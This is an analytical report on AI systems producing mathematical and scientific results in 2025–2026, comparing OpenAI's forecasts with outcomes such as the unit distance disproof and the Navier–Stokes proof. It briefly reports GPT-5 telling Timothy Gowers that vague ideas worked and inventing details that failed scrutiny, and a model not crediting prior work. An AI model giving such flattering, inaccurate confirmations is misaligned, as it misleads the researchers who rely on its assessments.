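Bubeck and Coester's collection, published on 20 November, contains case studies from mathematics, physics, astronomy, computer science, biology and materials science. Seven of its 14 authors worked at OpenAI. The collection includes four new results, all in mathematics or theoretical computer science, and describes what the model contributed to each.

One is the solution of Erdős problem 848, which really was open. The problem concerns sets of whole numbers up to *N* in which, for any two members *a* and *b* (including *a* = *b*), *ab* + 1 is divisible by the square of a prime. The numbers that leave remainder 7 when divided by 25 form such a set, because *ab* + 1 is always divisible by 25. They make up 4% of all numbers, and Erdős asked whether any such set could contain a larger share.

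Applying the condition to each number paired with itself shows only that a set can contain at most about 10.5% of all numbers. GPT-5 Pro suggested supposing that the set contains one stray number, whose remainder is neither 7 nor 18. Every other member must then also satisfy the condition when paired with the stray, which lowers the limit to about 5.5%. If the stray is even, the limit falls to 3.8%, which is below 4%, so a set with an even stray cannot be the largest. Working through the remaining cases completed the proof. Sawhney and Sellke describe the model's step as "sandwiched between two layers of human mathematics". The prompt drew on comments that other mathematicians had left on Bloom's website, and GPT-5 made numerous errors when it tried to develop its idea further.

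Christian Coester of Oxford studied a problem in which an algorithm must keep moving to stay inside a region that changes without warning, while travelling little further than if it had known all the changes in advance. He asked whether one natural strategy always stays within a fixed multiple of that ideal distance. In 16 minutes, GPT-5 constructed a case in which the strategy does arbitrarily badly. Part of the argument was wrong but easy to repair, and Coester was unsure whether he would have found the construction himself. He also wanted to raise the known lower bound on the multiple that any algorithm can achieve, which was √*d* in *d* dimensions. Coester devised the main plan for two dimensions. GPT-5 removed a technical obstacle and suggested splitting a higher-dimensional space into two-dimensional pieces, which raised the bound to about 1.11√*d*.

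In the other two cases, the model did most of the work. Bubeck and a colleague had conjectured an inequality about how often three small shapes occur in a tree, meaning a network without loops. A version of GPT-5 with additional software for mathematical research found a new proof of a simpler inequality, then proved the conjecture. People wrote the two prompts, rejected a few incorrect proofs and edited the text. The same system also answered a question from a 2012 conference about a growing network in which some points attract more connections than others. The question asked whether an observer can tell how much more from the final network alone. The system chose to study the share of points with only one connection, and proved that an observer can work out the answer from this share. People supplied some details of the proof. They left open a further part of the original question, about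 how quickly the estimate becomes accurate.

These results are new and correct, and the tree inequality is almost entirely the model's work, but the results are not very important. The authors call them "modest in scope", and the earlier paper that left the inequality open had three citations in ten years. Four days later, OpenAI's *How GPT‑5 helped mathematician Ernest Ryu solve a 40-year-old open problem* (2025) described a probably more important result about a widely used, faster variant of gradient descent, but in that case a mathematician used the model to explore ideas.

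Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist and one of the paper's authors, was more reserved. GPT-5 had saved him hours by finding a lemma he did not know, and had refuted several of his ideas within seconds. But when he gave it vague ideas, it replied that they worked and filled in details that did not survive scrutiny. He had not yet seen a language model make "a decisive contribution". Gowers asks for joint authorship with a student only if Gowers himself has struggled with the problem and found an idea that took more than his standard expertise. GPT-5 had not met that standard in its work with him.

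Derya Unutmaz, the immunologist who had praised o1-pro, showed GPT-5 Pro unpublished data on T cells exposed to a chemical that interferes with their use of sugar. The model proposed a mechanism that his laboratory had missed for years. It also predicted that brief exposure would make engineered T cells better at killing cancer cells. The laboratory had already confirmed this in an unpublished experiment, which makes the prediction better evidence than his account of o1-pro, although the laboratory had made that discovery without the model. Unutmaz wrote that publishing the findings would require several more experiments that GPT-5 had suggested.

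A success rate can't be calculated from these cases. OpenAI's *Early experiments in accelerating science with GPT‑5* (2025), the post that announced the paper, calls them "curated illustrations" and "not a systematic sample", and says the model is not autonomous. The cases do include some failures. The physicist Alexandru Lupsasca asked GPT-5 Pro for the symmetries of an equation about black holes, and it wrongly replied that there were none. It found them only after he gave it a simpler version of the problem, a hint he could choose well because he already knew the answer. The software that helped with the tree inequality had failed on a few Erdős problems. Tao estimated, as The Decoder later reported, that AI could solve 1–2% of open problems with minimal human help.

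### The forecasts of October and November

In September, Pachocki, Chen and colleagues discussed plans for an automated researcher that could generate new ideas (*From Vibe Coding to Vibe Researching*, 2025). In October, Altman announced internal goals of an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, but wrote that "we may totally fail". In the same post he forecast discoveries, and OpenAI revised that forecast on 6 November in *AI progress and recommendations* (2025).

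| Source | For 2026 | For 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Altman, June | "will likely see the arrival of systems that can figure out novel insights" | Not mentioned |
| Altman, October | "may be able to make small new discoveries" | "could be looking at big ones" |
| OpenAI, November | "expect AI to be capable of making very small discoveries" | "pretty confident" of "more significant discoveries", in 2028 "and beyond" |

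Between October and November, the forecast became firmer and smaller. "May" became "expect", while "small" became "very small" and "big" became "more significant".

This forecast mostly clarifies Altman's June essay, which didn't specify the size of an insight. But few readers would have taken "novel insights" to mean very small discoveries, and the company didn't correct the grander reading for months. The forecast is a clear retreat from Altman's guess in May that 2026 might bring "very large scientific discoveries".

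The new wording also made the forecast for 2026 very easy to meet. In the same post, OpenAI counted systems that discover new knowledge "either autonomously, or by making people more effective". By that standard, the solution of Erdős problem 848, which OpenAI published six weeks before 2026 began, already counted as a very small discovery.

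## The results of 2026 compared with the forecasts

OpenAI went into 2026 expecting AI to make "very small discoveries". In mathematics, its models had made much larger ones by the autumn.

### The unit distance conjecture

On 20 May, OpenAI (2026) announced that an unreleased model had disproved a conjecture by Erdős about a problem he posed in 1946. The problem is how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine points spaced one unit apart give 8 such pairs in a line and 12 in a three-by-three grid.

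For large *n*, Erdős did better by choosing the unit carefully. In a grid with spacing 1, a point has one neighbour at distance √*m* for every way of writing *m* as *a*² + *b*². Counting signs and order, there are 8 ways for *m* = 5, 16 for 5 × 13 and 32 for 5 × 13 × 17, so each suitable prime doubles the number of neighbours. But *m* cannot be much larger than *n*, or the distance won't fit in the grid, and this limits how many suitable primes *m* can include. So the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than *n*. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do substantially better, meaning that for any fixed *δ* above zero the number of pairs would eventually stay below *n*^(1+*δ*).

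The model found arrangements that break this limit. It replaced the grid with a sequence of richer number systems, whose elements form lattices in more and more dimensions, and flattened each lattice onto the plane. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, explain why this works. If *f* measures the dimension, the arrangement has at most *A*^*f* points, and the average point has at least *B*^*f* neighbours one unit away, where *A* and *B* are constants greater than 1. The average number of neighbours is then at least *n*^*δ*, with

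*δ* = log *B* / log *A*,

which does not shrink as *f* grows. A simple version of the argument gives a *δ* of about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, and a refinement by Will Sawin of Princeton gives 0.014.

The proof is correct. The nine mathematicians who wrote the *Remarks* checked it, and *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a version in Lean that assumes only two results from earlier work. The proof is also new, although most of its parts, including the number theory, already existed. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard said that the model had not credited similar ideas in the literature, which would be malpractice for a person who knew of them (both statements are from Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*).

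Timothy Gowers, who six months earlier had not yet seen a language model make a decisive contribution, wrote that he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, "without any hesitation". He had at first misheard that the model had proved the conjecture, and was relieved to learn that it had found a counterexample. A proof would probably have needed a major new idea, whereas he guessed that an expert could have found this construction with a few short hints, starting with "look for a counterexample". Most people had not looked for one because they believed Erdős. Thomas Bloom asked himself whether the result had improved the understanding of geometry, and his answer was a "moderated yes". By August, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the result had inspired at least five papers, one of which disproved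 another well-known conjecture.

The model did nearly all of the original mathematics. OpenAI gave a general-purpose reasoning model a collection of Erdős problems, and it produced this proof in one go. People then tidied the text using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Marcus, in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines*, objected that OpenAI had not said how many prompts had failed, so "we have a numerator but not a denominator". The missing number is a good reason not to infer how reliable the model is, but the proof is still a discovery.

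### The ten proofs of August

On 1 August, OpenAI published ten results that an internal version of its next major model, Astra, had found. One improves the limits on how densely spheres can fill high-dimensional space. Another shows that a "non-sofic" group exists, an algebraic structure that simpler ones cannot faithfully approximate. Quartz (2026) reported that the accompanying Lean proofs contain no "sorry", the word that marks a missing step.

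Several of the problems mattered a great deal to the people who worked on them. Henry Yuen had spent years studying how quickly the chance of winning every copy of a quantum game falls as players play more copies at once. In 2016 he proved a polynomial rate, and Astra proved an exponential one. In a comment Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Yuen wrote that Astra's proof starts where his paper left off and that he did not yet understand why anyone would have thought to try its approach.

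OpenAI was again criticized for overstating novelty after it announced that the problems had seen "no progress on the main result for at least a decade". Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University said the sphere-packing proof depends on an argument from a 2016 paper he co-wrote, but presents it as original. Francesco Fournier-Facio of Cambridge found that the key step for non-sofic groups combined ideas from papers of 2016 and 2019. He thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to give credit and blamed the company's "big PR machine". OpenAI changed the announcement and promised small updates to the paper, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*. The August theorems were new, but OpenAI understated earlier work on them. This is a lesser fault than the one of October 2025, when the Erdős problems in question already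 had published solutions.

It also gave no count of failures. Noam Brown acknowledged that "we did try other major problems without success", including Millennium Prize Problems, but added that OpenAI hadn't spent much on each and could "push test-time compute much further".

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, then gave the ten problems to his company's Claude Fable with a generic prompt and no internet access. It solved five within a day. So at least half had been within reach of a model that already existed, and part of OpenAI's achievement was trying them.

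### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For a fluid of constant density, they are

∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u*·∇)*u* = *ν*∇²*u* − ∇*p* + *f*, with ∇·*u* = 0,

where *u* is the velocity, *p* the pressure, *ν* the viscosity and *f* an external force such as gravity. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million to anyone who settles whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning that the speed somewhere grows without limit in a finite time. The official problem has four versions. A and B ask for a proof that flows without an external force stay smooth, while C and D ask for an example of a breakdown and allow a smooth force. On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof of C and D, checked in Lean.

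The force makes the problem easier, but it is still hard. One can choose a flow that blows up and define *f* as whatever balances the equation, but that force will usually blow up too. OpenAI's agents had to find a flow in which the enormous terms cancel so exactly that the remaining force is smooth. In their solution, a fluid that starts at rest develops a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches, becoming narrower and faster while its energy stays finite.

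OpenAI's result relied heavily on work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. They had worked out much of the strategy and built blow-ups from an infinite cascade of layers. Each layer had a smooth force, but the combined force was not smooth enough to meet the prize's conditions.

The result is therefore correct and new. The prize rules allow an external force, but most specialists wanted to know whether a fluid can blow up without one. In Howlett's *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago accepts that the prize question has been answered but says that "the most important problem is unsolved". Nine days after the announcement, three mathematicians proved that the blow-up disappears when the force is removed, so OpenAI's method cannot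 be extended to the unforced case.

People also directed this work much more than they had the unit distance proof. OpenAI's staff gave different versions of the problem to different groups of agents, which could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. About 100 agents solved a related problem for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. The staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler solution, and used Codex to pass useful ideas between groups. Partway through, they also switched to a version of the model that had been trained further. The successful group had about 10,000 agents, which finished the argument 88 hours after the first agents started.

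### The dispute over credit

OpenAI had started on 1 September because of a rumour. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Alpöge had worked on related problems for most of a year, using both Claude and OpenAI's models. By 22 August they had a Lean-checked proof of blow-up for the Euler equations with a force, which they announced about 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement.

According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI turned to forcing after hearing of their work. He asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on their Codex sessions, which contained all their drafts, and said he got no answer. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, he also alleged that Bubeck had pushed to leave Alpöge off a paper because Alpöge worked for a competitor.

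OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before publication. It said it had not accessed their user data to solve the problem, and that the proofs differ significantly. It credited the pair with priority on the forced Euler problem and said it would not claim the prize. But it wrote that, although this was "unlikely", it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models.

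Outsiders cannot settle that last point. Even on OpenAI's account, though, the rumour that someone else had succeeded was useful, because it prompted OpenAI to begin the search. Gowers had written of the unit distance problem that learning which way the answer goes can be worth far more than one bit of information. But OpenAI assigned agents to all four versions of Navier–Stokes, which counts against the idea that it knew from the start that the answer lay in forcing.

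### What the proofs cost

In 2023, Brown asked what people would pay for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis or a new cancer drug. Price estimates now exist for some mathematical results. Rybin (2026), in *On LLM Math Capabilities*, estimated that the unit distance proof used at most 2 million tokens, or $100 at $50 per million. This estimate relies on a guess that the full chain of thought was 20 times as long as the published summary. OpenAI put the tokens for the August solutions at "roughly $2,000". This seems to be the total for all ten, but the programmer and blogger Simon Willison read it as the price of each (Willison, 2026, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*). Either way, the figure excludes the tokens used on unsolved problems.

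Navier–Stokes cost far more. The agents wrote about 300 billion tokens across all the problems they tried, which Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, priced at $15 million using the public rate for GPT-6 Astra. About 130 billion of those tokens went on Navier–Stokes, so its share comes to

130/300 × $15 million = $6.5 million.

OpenAI used a stronger, unreleased model, so its cost may have been different, but Bubeck estimated it at several million dollars. Brown called the process "very expensive" and said that such costs tend to fall, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*. Several million dollars is a lot for a mathematics department to spend, though by Brown's reasoning it would be a low price for a cancer drug.

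Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* describes how OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October. The hypothesis was a standard assumption about how long computers need to solve certain logic problems.

On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with Claude, not with an OpenAI model. It consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, with no readable paper. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that every check of the code passed. He has since drafted a partial explanation that leaves the main inequality unproved, and there is also a shortened proof. Alpöge had guided Claude for months, whereas most of the 377 results that OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt, according to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. The proof is certainly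 a discovery, but it is harder to call it an insight while nobody can explain why it works.

### How much was due to reasoning?

Since o1, OpenAI has argued that RL and test-time compute would lead to discoveries, and the unit distance proof is the best evidence for this. A single general-purpose reasoning model found the proof without a team of agents. When OpenAI later gave its models the same problem with varying amounts of test-time compute, the success rate rose with the amount. Rybin found that longer reasoning improved the odds of success faster than running more separate attempts would have. This matches Brown's prediction, on a research problem rather than an exam.

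The later results are harder to attribute. Yuen had tried GPT-5.5 on his problem a month before Astra's proof, and it made little progress. That was one informal attempt, but it suggests the newer model mattered as well as its thinking time. For Navier–Stokes, OpenAI changed several things at once. It used a stronger model, had thousands of agents work together, and had people move ideas between them. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, attributes progress mainly to growing computing power, and says better pretraining has made models "much smarter even without using verbalized reasoning at all".

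The 2025 experiments on whether RL adds new abilities compared each model with its own base model. None of OpenAI's three announcements includes such a comparison, so the proofs do not settle whether RL enabled the models to find arguments they could not have found before, or made them more likely to produce arguments they could already find.

### Outside mathematics

The evidence is much thinner in other sciences. In February, OpenAI published a physics preprint in which GPT-5.2 proposed a formula for certain interactions between gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists had assumed for decades that these interactions were impossible. Researchers at Harvard and Cambridge verified the formula, and a physicist at UC Santa Barbara called the work "journal-level research", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*. The result is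 in theoretical physics, but people can check a formula in much the same way as mathematics.

The strongest case in biology from OpenAI's models is still Derya Unutmaz's from November 2025, in which GPT-5 Pro proposed a mechanism and predicted an experiment that his laboratory had already done. As for Brown's cancer drug, Pachocki wrote in September 2026 that "future aligned AI could" develop new therapies, which suggests that OpenAI had none to announce.

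Pachocki explained the imbalance by saying that current training methods generally improve easily measured abilities faster than those that are hard to quantify. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, November 2026) makes a similar point, describing a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. This is another example of the generator–verifier gap, since Lean can check a proof but a drug still has to be tested in trials.

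### How the forecasts did

Altman's forecast of June 2025, that 2026 would "likely see the arrival of systems that can figure out novel insights", came true in mathematics. The unit distance proof alone is enough to show this, since it was new, correct and important, and the model found it largely by itself. The more cautious forecasts of "small new discoveries", from October 2025, and "very small discoveries", from November, were too low. The "more significant discoveries" that OpenAI expected in 2028 and beyond arrived in mathematics about two years early. Altman's offhand guess of May 2025, that 2026 might bring "very large scientific discoveries", was closer than the cautious forecasts, if mathematics counts as a science.

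OpenAI's researchers also underestimated the pace of progress. In the summer of 2025, Alex Wei called the Millennium Prize Problems "still very far away", just over a year before his company solved one. Outside mathematics and theoretical computer science, however, the gluon formula would support little more than the forecast of "small new discoveries".

OpenAI also said that it had met its goal of an automated research intern by September 2026. In July, Brown had told Palazzolo, a reporter at The Information, that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human intern for most tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, defines the intern as a system that can carry out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition sets no minimum success rate. Over the previous six months, more than half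 of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI therefore met the goal by its own definition, which allows for a lot of supervision.

In November, OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) that its agents now completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but failed at 75% of those that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model.
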